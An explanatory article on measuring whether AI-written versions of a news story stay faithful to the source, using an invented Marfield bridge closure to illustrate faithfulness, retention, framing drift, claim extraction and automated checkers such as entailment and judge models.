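# Checking factual consistency when AI rewrites one story for many readers

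## One story in many versions, and what can go wrong

News organisations have always adapted their reports. A paper cuts an agency story from 900 words to 90, a youth programme retells the evening bulletin in simpler words, and a translator turns it into Spanish. Each adaptation took a person some time, so most stories existed in a handful of forms at most. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have removed that limit. Given a report and a description of a reader, a model can write a new text within seconds. The new text can be shorter or longer, in another language, at another reading level, in a warmer or drier tone, or from the viewpoint of a farmer instead of a commuter. The original report is the *source*, and each AI-written adaptation of it for a particular reader or group is a *version*.

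When publishers make versions for their own apps and sites, they start from an article their editors have approved, and they can keep a copy of everything they send out. Readers can also ask a chatbot to rewrite a story, and then the publisher never sees the result. The chatbot may have mixed several publishers' reports, which leaves no single source to check its text against.

### From hand-built articles to "liquid content"

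Adar, Gearig and colleagues (*PersaLog*, 2017) described personalised article text as a new form of journalism and built a tool for it, a small programming language with an editor. Journalists could use it to make the text or charts of an existing article change with the reader. Newspapers had already done this case by case. The forerunners they cite include a 2015 New York Times feature on the best and worst places to grow up, subtitled "How Your Area Compares", and a 2013 post by Scott Klein of ProPublica, "How To Edit 52,000 Stories at Once".

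In a personalised feed, software only chooses which finished articles each reader gets, so an editor needs to read each article once, however many people receive it. When the text itself changes from reader to reader, somebody has to write and check every version, which is the difficulty Klein's title describes. Adar and colleagues offered their tool largely as a way to reduce that work.

Nieman Lab's *35 prototypes, one year, and lots learned* (2018) describes a simpler BBC prototype, Incremental, which split a story into segments and let the reader take the same content as a video clip, a short text or a long one. Knight Lab's *Personalize My Story* (2019) describes a student project at Northwestern University to make articles adapt automatically. Students were to write templates, which are articles with slots and optional sentences that software fills in according to the reader's age,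 gender, race or location. The organisers asked whether such articles might "manipulate, persuade, inform, or engage people more effectively".

Wang and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Readers' Perceptions of Personalized News Articles*, tested a template of this kind on readers. One group read 202 words of national statistics on gun violence in the United States. The other read a personalised article, averaging 295 words, that kept nearly all of these statistics and added details matched to the reader. A man in urban Illinois, for example, also learned of a shooting in Chicago two days before the study, his state's rate of gun deaths, and the share of men among firearm suicides. The local paragraph opened with a warning that the problem might be nearer to him than he thought. Even if every figure were right, the personalised article would still have shifted the emphasis from a national problem towards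 a personal threat.

Of 300 participants, 237 gave usable answers, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any rating, including fairness and clarity. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, and the extra length makes the comparison harder to interpret. The study also points to a limit of using reader feedback as a check, since each participant saw only one text and had nothing to compare it with.

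The great advantage of templates was that a person had written every sentence a reader could see, so an editor who read the template and checked the data behind it had in effect read all the versions. A language model writes each version separately, so an error in one may not appear in another.

By December 2024, a contributor to Nieman Lab had built a slider that shortens a story from one paragraph to a two-word headline. Nieman Lab's *A new generation of knowledge management tools* (2024) predicted a system that would notice how fast someone scrolled and simplify the language if needed, or add background for a reader whose history suggested a gap in their knowledge.

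The Indian news site Scroll has built two sliders that adapt an article in different ways and carry different risks. In Scroll's *Atomic*, a collection of experiments, the detail slider reveals the article's original paragraphs in order of importance, so it can leave out a fact but cannot misstate one. The complexity slider has six levels, from the original through "Beginner" to "Expert", and any level that rewords the story can both leave out facts and misstate them. Scroll has since used the idea in a newsroom tool, Factivo 2.0, which turns one piece of journalism into several formats. The reason, according to JournalismAI's *Scroll*, is that someone reading about India's Union Budget often wants to know what it means for them, which a standard report may not tell them.

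This practice has come to be called "liquid content", which Digiday's *WTF is liquid content?* explains as one story that takes different shapes according to a reader's signals and preferences. Sannuta Raghu, who heads Scroll's AI lab, compiled a "Directory of Liquid Content" during a fellowship in 2024. Digital Content Next's *The renewed relevance of flexible content systems* (2025) reports that, for Raghu, the aim is less to move a text between formats than to hold information so that it fits "any container on demand".

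Nic Newman, a senior research associate at the Reuters Institute, used the term "liquid content" at a London publishers' summit in July 2026 with readers' chatbots in mind. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Claude's ability to remix 'liquid content' is 'serious challenge for news media'* that Newman had asked Claude about the British heatwaves. Claude replied in a question-and-answer format, drew graphs that a reader could filter by part of the world, and showed the weather service's warnings. Newman expects audiences to like this and want more. He also pointed to ChatGPT Pulse, which compiles a morning digest from a user's chats and calendar without being asked. Nine years earlier, adapting a story this way had required a journalist with a special tool, but now anyone with a phone could do it.

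### Three separate questions

Whoever does the rewriting, three things can go wrong, and a check for one will not reliably catch the others.

1. Does each version contain only claims that the source supports?
2. Do the versions keep the same essential facts?
3. Do the versions suggest the same reading of events?

An invented story shows how the answers differ. The Mill Road bridge in the town of Marfield is about to close for repairs. The local newspaper's report contains seven facts, and its editors mark four of them, E1 to E4, as *essential facts*, meaning facts, figures, attributions or qualifications without which a reader would misunderstand the story. A language model then writes three versions, one in plain English, one in Spanish and one for shopkeepers.

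| Fact in the source | Plain-English version | Spanish version | Shopkeepers' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: Marfield's Mill Road bridge closes on 4 May | present | present | present |
| E2: engineers say it may not be safe for lorries over 7.5 tonnes | "the bridge is unsafe" | present | present |
| E3: traders say closure could cost shops a fifth of their takings | absent | absent | present |
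| E4: ambulances keep access by a temporary crossing | present | present | absent |
| The bridge stays closed for six months | present | "six weeks" | present |
| Two of its eight supports have corroded | present | absent | absent |
| Repairs cost £2.4 million | absent | present | present |

The plain-English version misstates the engineers' warning, which was about heavy lorries and was given as a possibility. "The bridge is unsafe" leaves out the lorries, the "may" and the engineers. A parent who reads it on 2 May might well keep a child from walking across.

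*Entailment* determines whether the source supports a statement like this one. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The Marfield report entails that the bridge will still be shut in October, even though that sentence does not appear in it, because six months from 4 May runs into November. It does not entail that the bridge is unsafe, since everything in the report could be true of a safe bridge. A *claim* is a single statement that someone can check against the source in this way. A claim that the source does not support, such as the claim that the bridge is unsafe, is an *addition*.

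The Spanish version has a worse error. Six weeks from 4 May is 15 June, and anyone who plans around that date will find the bridge shut for more than four months longer. This is a *contradiction*, a claim that cannot be true if the source is. The plain-English version's mistake is not a contradiction, because the bridge could still turn out to be unsafe for everybody.

*Faithfulness* is the share of a version's claims that the source supports. Each of the three versions makes five claims. The plain-English and Spanish versions each get four right, so both score 0.8, although one only stretches a warning while the other gets the length of the closure wrong. The shopkeepers' version gets all five right and scores 1.0.

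What it lacks is the ambulances. A source fact that a version leaves out is an *omission*, and *retention* is the share of the source's essential facts that a version keeps. The plain-English version keeps two of the four, E1 and E4, since it has mangled E2 and dropped E3. The Spanish and the shopkeepers' versions keep three each, a retention of 0.75. Note that the Spanish error about the six weeks does not touch this figure, because the editors did not list the length of the closure as essential. (Perhaps they should have.)

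Two versions with equal retention can also keep different facts. The Spanish version lacks the traders and the shopkeepers' version lacks the ambulances, so two neighbours could each read three-quarters of the essential facts and still misunderstand each other when they discuss the story. *Divergence* measures how far two versions differ in the essential facts they keep, from 0 when they keep the same set to 1 when the sets have no overlap.

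On the scores so far, the shopkeepers' version is the best of the three, with full faithfulness and retention at least as high as the others'. Yet it tells shopkeepers about a long closure, a bill of £2.4 million and the loss of a fifth of the shops' takings, but leaves out the arrangement that keeps the ambulances running. The closure comes across as something the town is doing to its traders. *Framing* is the reading of events that a text suggests by selection, emphasis, wording and attribution. *Framing drift* is a difference in framing between a version and its source, or between versions. A Semafor opinion piece from June 2025 raised the broader worry that personal news bubbles might deepen polarisation even if everything people read in them were accurate.

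A publisher could fairly defend leaving the cost of the repairs or the number of corroded supports out of a shopkeepers' version, because that version is meant to select what shopkeepers want to know, such as the effect on their takings. The same defence fails for E4, if the editors were right to call it essential. The paper's front page still has the ambulances, but a shopkeeper with an elderly mother across the river will draw a false conclusion if the shopkeepers' version omits E4. Whether an omission is acceptable therefore depends on the list of essential facts. The editors need to settle that list before the versions exist, or they'll be tempted to fit it to whatever the model has kept.

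### Which changes are legitimate

A version that changed nothing would be useless, so a check has to allow many changes. The wording may change, so a writer can replace "closes" with "shuts" or split a long sentence into two short ones. The order may change, so a version for shopkeepers can put the traders' estimate in the first paragraph and the engineers in the fourth. Examples may also change, and a writer may explain the loss of a fifth of takings as £200 in every £1,000.

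Facts, attributions and the degree of certainty must stay the same in every version. Any version that mentions the date, the six months or the £2.4 million must keep them unchanged. Changing "Traders say closure could cost shops a fifth of their takings" to "closure will cost shops a fifth of their takings" would turn an interested party's estimate into the newspaper's own forecast. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* that media professionals draw a similar line. They will let AI handle form but want to keep control of meaning themselves.

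Keeping to this line is harder than stating it. Certainty in English often depends on one short word, such as "may" or "could", and a model told to simplify is likely to drop short words that seem unnecessary. Reordering any one sentence is harmless, but a version that puts every loss at the top and every precaution at the bottom has drifted without breaking a rule. Examples can also bring in outside facts. If the plain-English version explained 7.5 tonnes as the weight of a large removal lorry, that would help the reader and might be true, but the Marfield report does not entail it. By the definition above it is an addition, and someone has to check it against another source.

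### Who or what does the checking

An editor can check three versions of a bridge story by hand, but with thousands of versions, most of the checking has to be automated. A *checker* is any automatic method that decides whether a text supports a claim. One common kind is the *judge model*, a language model prompted to give a verdict. For example, the prompt might include a report on the bridge and ask whether it supports the sentence "the bridge is unsafe".

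This kind of checker compares texts, and it will pass every claim in the shopkeepers' version. To find out whether the description of the reader caused the model to leave out the ambulances, an editor needs a different test, a *matched-pair audit*, which changes only the described reader and compares the outputs. The editor sends the model the same Marfield report with the same instructions, once for "a shopkeeper" and once for "a nurse". A language model's output varies from run to run, so a single pair proves little. But if the nurse's version includes the ambulances every time and the shopkeeper's version omits them in nine runs out of ten, the description of the reader is causing the omission.

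## Listing the facts that every version should keep

Retention and divergence both depend on the list of essential facts (E1 to E4 in the Marfield story), so a bad list makes both scores unreliable. The editors write the list once, from the source, and check each version against it, so a thousand versions need a thousand comparisons. Comparing the versions with one another would take 499,500, and each comparison would show only that two texts differ, not which one had lost something important.

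A fixed list also holds every version to the same standard. Without one, a judge model has to decide which facts matter for each version, and it may decide differently each time. A person checking the shopkeepers' version may not notice that it leaves out ambulances, because the text can read smoothly without them.

### From article to list

Each fact on the list has to make sense without the article. Suppose the Marfield report includes the sentence "Engineers said last week that it may not be safe for lorries over 7.5 tonnes." Someone reading only that sentence couldn't tell what "it" is or which week the engineers spoke. The list should instead use "Engineers said in the third week of April that Marfield's Mill Road bridge may not be safe for lorries over 7.5 tonnes."

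Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present Claimify, a tool that uses a language model to extract factual claims. It keeps the checkable part of each sentence, replaces unclear words based on the surrounding text, and splits the result into claims. In their example, "They will update the policy next year", the words "they", "the policy" and "next year" all need replacing. Claimify discards a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning even with the context. It puts the words it has inferred in brackets, so an editor can see what the source did not spell out.

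Some claims look complete but lack context. Metropolitansky and Larson take "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might find Smith opposing regulation of something else and call the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson test for this by adding the missing context and seeing whether the verdict changes. In the Marfield example, E4 needs the words "by a temporary crossing", because "ambulances keep access" alone would also fit a version telling people that ambulances can still drive over the old bridge.

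Claimify is meant for fact-checkers, who want to know whether a claim is true, but an editor comparing versions needs something slightly different. Claimify's instructions give "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as a sentence with nothing to verify, which makes sense for someone who has to look for evidence. But "the bridge may not be safe for heavy lorries" has much the same form, and a tool that discarded it would delete E2 if the report gave the warning without naming the engineers. Sentences with an unclear meaning should also go to an editor, because a version can't lose marks for omitting or changing a fact that isn't on the list.

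A list of facts can therefore be accurate but incomplete. Metropolitansky and Larson tested four methods of extracting claims on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The source text supported 99% of the claims from both Claimify and an older method, VeriScore, but Claimify's claims covered 88% of the checkable details in the text, while VeriScore's covered only 56%.

News sentences contain more names and figures than most. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, had four models split 1,000 compound sentences from news items into claims, then counted how many of the names, dates and numbers appeared in at least one claim. On the first attempt the models lost 5% to 18% of them, although the count required exact wording and so treated some harmless rephrasings as losses. Sending each model a list of what it had dropped raised the share kept by Gemini Flash from 84% to nearly 100%, but the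 share kept by the smaller Qwen3-8B rose only from 83% to 88%.

Splitting can also lose the link between two facts. If the report says that the bridge is closing because two supports have corroded, a crude split lists the closure and the corrosion but not that one caused the other. The procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a separate step to identify such relationships before the model splits anything.

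### Keeping "engineers say" and "may"

Rewrites are most likely to lose the words that show who made a claim and how certain it is. Extraction guidelines differ on how to handle these words. *BenchIE* (2021), a test for software that extracts facts from text, has annotators record the birthplace and the attribution in "Conspiracy theorists say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya" as separate facts. This would be a serious flaw in a list of essential facts, because a version could drop the conspiracy theorists and still get credit for the birthplace.

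Tran and colleagues told their models to keep the reporting verb and never to turn reported intentions into events. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the AI summaries in Google's search results, the researchers asked for the speaker to be included wherever it is part of the meaning, and for vague text to stay equally vague. *FactAppeal* (2025) goes further and labels whether each fact in a news text rests on a source and whether the text names that source. An editor could copy this by adding a column for the speaker to the list of facts.

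Telling a model to keep a claim's certainty unchanged only partly works. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on paraphrasing single sentences from scientific papers. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models raised it more often than they lowered it. Instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the certainty unchanged reduced the average only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Extracting facts is the same kind of task, though the rate may be lower because it allows less freedom than paraphrasing.

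If the extractor shortens E2 to "The bridge is unsafe", the plain-English version gets credit for E2 because it makes the same mistake, and its retention rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The Spanish and shopkeepers' versions correctly report the warning, but that does not entail that the bridge is unsafe, so they lose credit for E2 and their retention falls from 0.75 to 0.5. This reverses the ranking, and the same error will affect every comparison between versions that uses the list.

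Checking each version's faithfulness to the full article would still catch "the bridge is unsafe", provided that the extractor also copies claims from the versions accurately. If it drops "engineers say" from an accurate version, the checker will report an addition that the version never made. The extractor may also correct a version's error, changing "six weeks" in the Spanish version to "six months" because the rest of the story suggests it. For this reason, the extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) requires the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong.

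The list is also the part that takes people the least time to check. An editor can compare its four lines with the article in a few minutes and catch mistakes that would otherwise affect every score. Questions that researchers put to judge models would serve as a guide. One question in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) is whether a summary omits words such as "may" or "suggests" and so overstates a conclusion.

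### From the Pyramid Method to atomic claims

Scoring a text against a reusable list of small facts goes back to the Pyramid Method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004 for judging summaries. Because they assumed that no single summary is best, several people summarise the same document. Experts then break the summaries into content units, which are pieces of information that may be worded differently. As *Artemis* (2020) explains, "Court indicted two men" and "Two men have been indicted" express one unit, and a unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. According to *QAPyramid* (2024), experts need to make the units only once to test any number of systems.

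*A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) gives the score of a summary with *k* units as

Pyramid score = (w₁ + … + wₖ) / (sum of the *k* largest weights available).

Suppose four reporters summarise the Marfield story. All four mention the closing date, three mention the lorries, two the traders and one the ambulances, so the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A text with the date and the ambulances scores (4 + 1) / (4 + 3), or 0.71. A text with the date and the lorries scores 1. The weights reflect what reporters tend to mention, so the ambulances get the lowest weight here, although the editors marked that fact as essential too.

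*On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes a 2019 revision that simplified the method by dropping the weights. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed "atomic content units", which are small enough that splitting them further would not make a human judge's decision clearer. In the same year, Min and colleagues published FActScore, which reverses the procedure. It splits the model's own text into atomic facts and calculates the share that a reference supports, much as the faithfulness score does.

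### How small should a claim be?

Nobody has settled what "atomic" means. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) borrows from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism to define an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact, but acknowledges that the definition has long been disputed. Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their evaluation because splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim for each state, and then further into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

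Claims that are too large hide errors. Tran and colleagues describe a scientific claim with three parts, two of them true and one false, which a checker accepted as a whole because the evidence for the true parts outweighed the rest. When they split the claim, the false part stood out. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, splitting raised the checker's accuracy from 54% to 80%. (The paper gives two accounts of how the verdicts on the parts combine into one, by majority or by letting any false part decide, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret.)

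Claims that are too small also cause problems. With splitting instructions modelled on FActScore, accuracy fell by 9 points on FEVER, a set of mostly simple claims, and by 20 points on claims about Covid-19, compared with not splitting. Tran and colleagues attribute the drop to too many fragments and lost qualifications. In one case, the extraction turned a report that people "said they thought" something into a plain statement that they believed it.

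Splitting facts also changes the retention score. If somebody splits E1 into "Marfield has a bridge", "the bridge is on Mill Road", "the bridge closes" and "the closure starts on 4 May", the list has seven essential items, and the shopkeepers' version keeps six of them. Its retention rises from 0.75 to 0.86, although it still leaves out the ambulances. It is sensible to make each essential fact large enough that losing it would mislead somebody, and to keep its speaker, figure and qualification with it. The best size for an automatic checker may be different. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checkers differed in the size of claim they were most confident about, although a confident checker can be wrong.

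### The Semantic Scaffold

In September 2026, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow combined a reusable list of facts with a division into main and supporting facts (*Preserving What Matters*, 2026). They did this because their existing method no longer separated one model from another. In that method, a judge model read a document and its summary and gave marks out of ten for faithfulness, completeness, clarity and absence of hallucination (material that a model invents). Across five summarising models and three public collections of scientific papers, government reports and patents, the average mark for absence of hallucination was never below 9.97. The paper calls this crowding of marks at the top of the scale *saturation*.

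A high score for avoiding invented facts can be accurate, but it doesn't show whether a summary kept the right facts. On 445 contracts, the judge model's hallucination scores for eight models rounded to 1.00 out of 1, and a fact-by-fact check also found that at least 95% of the facts in the summaries were accurate. But the summaries contained between 6% and 20% of the contracts' listed facts.

The marks failed in a different way when the team asked the models to condense each group of related documents into a single summary of under 100 words. Hallucination marks dropped from about 10 to between 3.6 and 7. After inspecting 30 of the low-scoring summaries, Fahimi and colleagues concluded that the judge model was mostly mistaking omission for invention. It compared each summary with a reference text of 450 to 600 words. For example, it penalised a correct statement that a permit programme had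 been amended, because the reference also gave the law's number and year. A phone alert about the Marfield bridge could likewise lose marks for invention because it leaves out the £2.4 million.

Some of the drop may have been justified. In the fact-by-fact check of these short summaries, accuracy ranged from 73% for one of the team's internal models to 99% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet the judge model gave that internal model the best hallucination scores of the five.

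The team's replacement, the Semantic Scaffold, has GPT-4.1 extract the document's facts once and label each a main point, a supporting detail or "other". GPT-4.1 then decides, fact by fact, whether a summary conveys it. The Fact Preservation Score is

FPS = (Ms / Mc) × (1 − Ss / Sc).

Mc is the number of main facts in the scaffold, and Ms is the number that the summary keeps. Sc and Ss are the same counts for supporting facts. The first factor is retention. The second shrinks as the summary includes more supporting facts. Because the two are multiplied, the score is zero if either factor is zero. In the Marfield story, Mc is 4 and Sc is 3 (the six months, the corroded supports and the cost).

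| Text | Ms | Ss | Retention | FPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-English version | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Spanish version | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Shopkeepers' version | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Alert with E1 to E4 only | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full retelling with all seven facts | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show which kinds of text the formula suits. An alert or a digest is meant to leave detail out, so one that repeats everything has failed. A full-length retelling for a Spanish-speaking reader succeeds if it keeps all seven facts, but FPS scores it zero. Fahimi and colleagues recommend the score for briefings and news-style digests, and warn against relying on it alone where readers need the supporting detail. For full-length versions, an editor should report the two shares separately.

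An error can also raise a version's FPS. The Spanish version scores 0.50, twice as high as the shopkeepers' version, only because it gives the length of the closure as "six weeks" instead of "six months". The wrong figure does not convey the original detail, so the version counts as having one fewer supporting detail. With the right figure, it would score 0.25. FPS therefore needs to be used with a check for contradictions.

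Two companion scores cover other kinds of content. The Question Preservation Score applies the same formula to questions that the document answers. It is more lenient because a summary gets credit if a reader could work out the answer from it. The Entity Preservation Score is the share of listed attributes of people, organisations and things that the new version keeps. It has no penalty for detail, so it is better suited to a full-length adaptation.

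The models' scores varied widely, with FPS on the contracts ranging from 0.16 to 0.50. But a wide spread does not mean the ranking is right, and the team had no human preferences to check it against. On a second collection, of screenshots, the human-written summaries scored 0.40 on FPS, below seven of the eight models.

### Who decides what is essential

In the Semantic Scaffold, GPT-4.1 decides which facts matter, and the team has not yet tested its labels against people's judgement. The model's instructions put "metadata, dates, boilerplate" under "other", which does not count towards any score. That may suit a contract, but a news editor would have to change it, or the closing date of a bridge could be left out of the scoring. Because the same model lists the facts and checks versions against the list, a fact it overlooks in the article will never count as missing from a version.

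Editors know their readers and are responsible for the result, but they won't always agree on which facts are essential. Metropolitansky and Larson call the question of which claims deserve checking subjective. Their three annotators did a related task, marking which sentences contained a factual claim. Agreement began at 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, and rose to 0.72 after practice and discussion. Alpha was about 0.25 when Belem and colleagues asked people which of two sentences sounded more certain. Choosing essential facts probably takes at least as much judgement as spotting factual claims, so two editors should mark the list separately and then discuss their differences.

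Different readers also need different facts. A nurse in Marfield needs the details of the temporary crossing, and a shopkeeper needs the traders' estimate. The safest approach is to write a common list of facts that every version must keep, then add facts for particular readers without removing any from the list. The list has to be short, or every version will become the full article. In one newsroom test, 31 of 342 facts were chosen as essential.

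A model can help by proposing facts for the list, as long as an editor makes the final choice, because a single entry can change the result. If Marfield's editors add the six months as a fifth essential fact, retention falls from 0.75 to 0.6 for the Spanish version and rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for the plain-English version, while the shopkeepers' version moves ahead of both at 0.8.

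## Comparing one version with its source

Comparing a version with its source takes two checks that run in opposite directions. Checking from version to source means looking in the source for support for each claim the version makes, and it finds additions and contradictions. Checking from source to version means looking in the version for each essential fact, and it finds omissions. Each direction has its own score:

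Faithfulness = (claims in the version that the source supports) / (all claims in the version)

Retention = (essential facts that the version supports) / (all essential facts on the list)

In the faithfulness formula, the source has to entail the claim, while in the retention formula, the version has to entail the fact.

| Marfield version | Claims without support | Faithfulness | Essential facts kept | Retention |
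|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-English | "the bridge is unsafe" | 4/5 = 0.80 | E1, E4 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Spanish | "six weeks" | 4/5 = 0.80 | E1, E2, E4 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Shopkeepers' | none | 5/5 = 1.00 | E1, E2, E3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

"The bridge is unsafe" counts against the plain-English version twice, because it adds a claim and replaces E2. Either score is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A version containing only "Mill Road bridge closes on 4 May" would have a faithfulness of 1 and a retention of 0.25. One with all seven facts and ten invented ones would have a retention of 1 and a faithfulness of 7/17, or 0.41.

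*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pair of scores for summaries, but measures faithfulness by counting sentences. In its example, one of three sentences is correct (33%) and the summary covers three of four key facts (75%). Counting sentences makes the faithfulness score depend on how the facts are divided into sentences. If the Spanish version put the date and the "six weeks" in one sentence and its other three facts in another, half its sentences would be wrong, although four of its five claims are right.

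Counting claims has a similar weakness, because a person or model has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models listed the factual claims in news articles. The models averaged between 14 and 22 claims per article, and GPT-4o's lists alone ranged from 9 to 72. The editors' list fixes the denominator of the retention formula, but the denominator for faithfulness varies because each version makes its own claims. At best, a publisher can use the same extractor and prompt for every version it compares.

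Omissions are harder to check than additions. A checker can underline an invented sentence, but a missing fact leaves nothing to underline. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, therefore changed the source instead. Applied to Marfield, their method would keep the shopkeepers' version fixed and alter E4 in the report, so that ambulances had to make a detour. A language model would then calculate how probable the wording of the version is after each report:

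Δ = (average log-probability of the version's words, given the source) − (the same, given the altered source)

Δ is large if the version mentions the ambulance crossing, because it then fits the altered report badly, and stays near zero if the version leaves the crossing out. The team tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without it. It ranked the incomplete summary as the more suspicious 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the best existing checker they tried. The result fell to between 59% and 62% when the team allowed for how much Δ moved after harmless rewordings of the source, because much of the signal came from the wording rather than the fact.

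With a list of essential facts, it is simpler to check whether the version covers each one. *OmitEHR* (2026), a tool for summaries of hospital records, rates separately whether a source sentence is important and whether the summary covers it. Its coverage scale has a useful middle level for content that a text reflects only indirectly. "Emergency services will run as normal" would fall at that level for E4, and an editor should probably see it before a program counts E4 as fully covered.

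### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. These outcomes correspond closely to a supported claim, a contradiction and an addition, so researchers tried early on to use such models without modification. One attempt got 52% of its verdicts right, barely better than chance.

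Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to length. Developers had trained the models on pairs of single sentences, and researchers were feeding them entire articles. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. Their remedy has four steps:

1. Split the source and the version into sentences.
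2. Run the model on every pair of a source sentence and a version sentence.
3. For each version sentence, keep the highest entailment probability, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these maxima.

For the same example, the pairs gave these probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
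| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The bottom row averages 0.67, but it would average 0.985 without the third sentence. An editor should look at that sentence's score of 0.04 before the average, because it shows which sentence to fix. The average also gets less informative as the text gets longer, since a version with nineteen perfect sentences and one false one would still score 0.95.

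The sentence-by-sentence method can flag true claims that rest on more than one source sentence. "The bridge will still be shut in October" follows from the closing date and the six-month duration together. If the Marfield report gives these in different sentences, neither sentence alone entails the claim, so the method will flag it. This is a problem for adapted news because a large part of adapting a story well is combining two facts into one useful sentence.

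*Faithful by Design* (2026) applied an entailment model to a task much like the Marfield one. Three language models each summarised 200 clinical trials for three audiences, producing 1,800 summaries. A summary's faithfulness score was the share of its sentences to which the entailment model gave a probability above 0.5, with the whole trial record as the premise. Using the whole record meant the model could in principle combine facts, but Laban and colleagues found this arrangement unreliable for long texts. The score also measures only whether the record supports the summary, so a summary for patients could leave out a side effect without lowering its score.

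### Question-and-answer checks

Other checkers use a model to write questions, answer them once from the source and once from the version, and compare the answers. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, used only questions answered with "yes", "no" or "unknown", so a simple program can compare the answers. Their scheme suits the Marfield errors well.

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the version | Finding |
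|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bridge close on 4 May? | Yes | Yes (all three) | Supported |
| Will it reopen before July? | No | Yes (Spanish) | Contradiction |
| Is it unsafe for everybody? | Unknown | Yes (plain-English) | Addition |
| Can ambulances still get across? | Yes | Unknown (shopkeepers') | Omission |

The errors a quiz can find depend on which text its questions come from. If the shopkeepers' version leaves out the ambulances, questions generated from that version alone are unlikely to cover them. Gilhuly and Shahzad generated their questions from the summaries, so their check was good at finding additions and contradictions but could detect almost no omissions. To check that every version keeps the essential facts, an editor could write one question for each fact and use the same questions for every version. Gilhuly and Shahzad's scoring also counts a question as consistent when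 both texts give "unknown", so a few irrelevant questions will raise the score.

Gilhuly and Shahzad ran the quiz on summaries of 6,370 BBC articles, alongside a check that splits each summary into facts and asks GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the article supports them. They also tested the checkers by comparing each summary with itself, where a perfect checker would find no errors. The quiz gave the expected answer 83% to 87% of the time and the fact-by-fact check 87% to 93%. One of the summarising methods, TextRank, only copies two sentences from the article, so it can hardly invent anything, but the quiz gave it a consistency of 0.80 and the fact-by-fact check 0.88. A newsroom can repeat this test by using its checker to compare unchanged articles with themselves.

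Summaries written by BBC journalists scored lowest, at 0.62 and 0.69. These summaries appear above the article and often include details that the body doesn't repeat. A checker that receives only the body will treat those details as invented. The source text given to the checker should therefore include the headline and introduction.

### Judge models that go claim by claim

Most judge-model checks now follow the pattern set by FActScore, described earlier, of splitting the text into small claims and having a model decide on each. The instructions for the second step vary. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), the judge model has to copy out the source sentence that supports each claim it accepts, so an editor can check it. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the judge model is given a document and a single sentence, and is instructed to allow changes of style and to mark the sentence as unfaithful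 "when in doubt".

Song and colleagues have a judge model sort each sentence of a summary into one of nine categories and give a short reason. The categories include a wrong name, a wrong circumstance such as a time or place, and information from outside the source. To check for omissions, a separate prompt gives the model the summary and a list of key facts. The model marks each fact as present or absent and gives the numbers of the sentences that convey it. Asking the model to explain its reasoning helped it find errors, but plain instructions worked best for checking key facts.

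Checking a thousand Marfield versions this way takes about 5,000 verdicts for faithfulness and 4,000 for retention, so cost matters. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to produce realistic factual errors and trained a small model on them. With 770 million parameters, the model matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. The training examples also included claims that draw on several sentences, which the sentence-pair method handles badly.

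*ThinknCheck* (2026) is a one-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. It slightly outscored a MiniCheck model seven times its size, but its results fell close to chance without the reasoning step. Several companies have released "decision models", which return a probability for a yes-or-no question instead of writing text. In November 2026, five of them led the public ranking of checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document.

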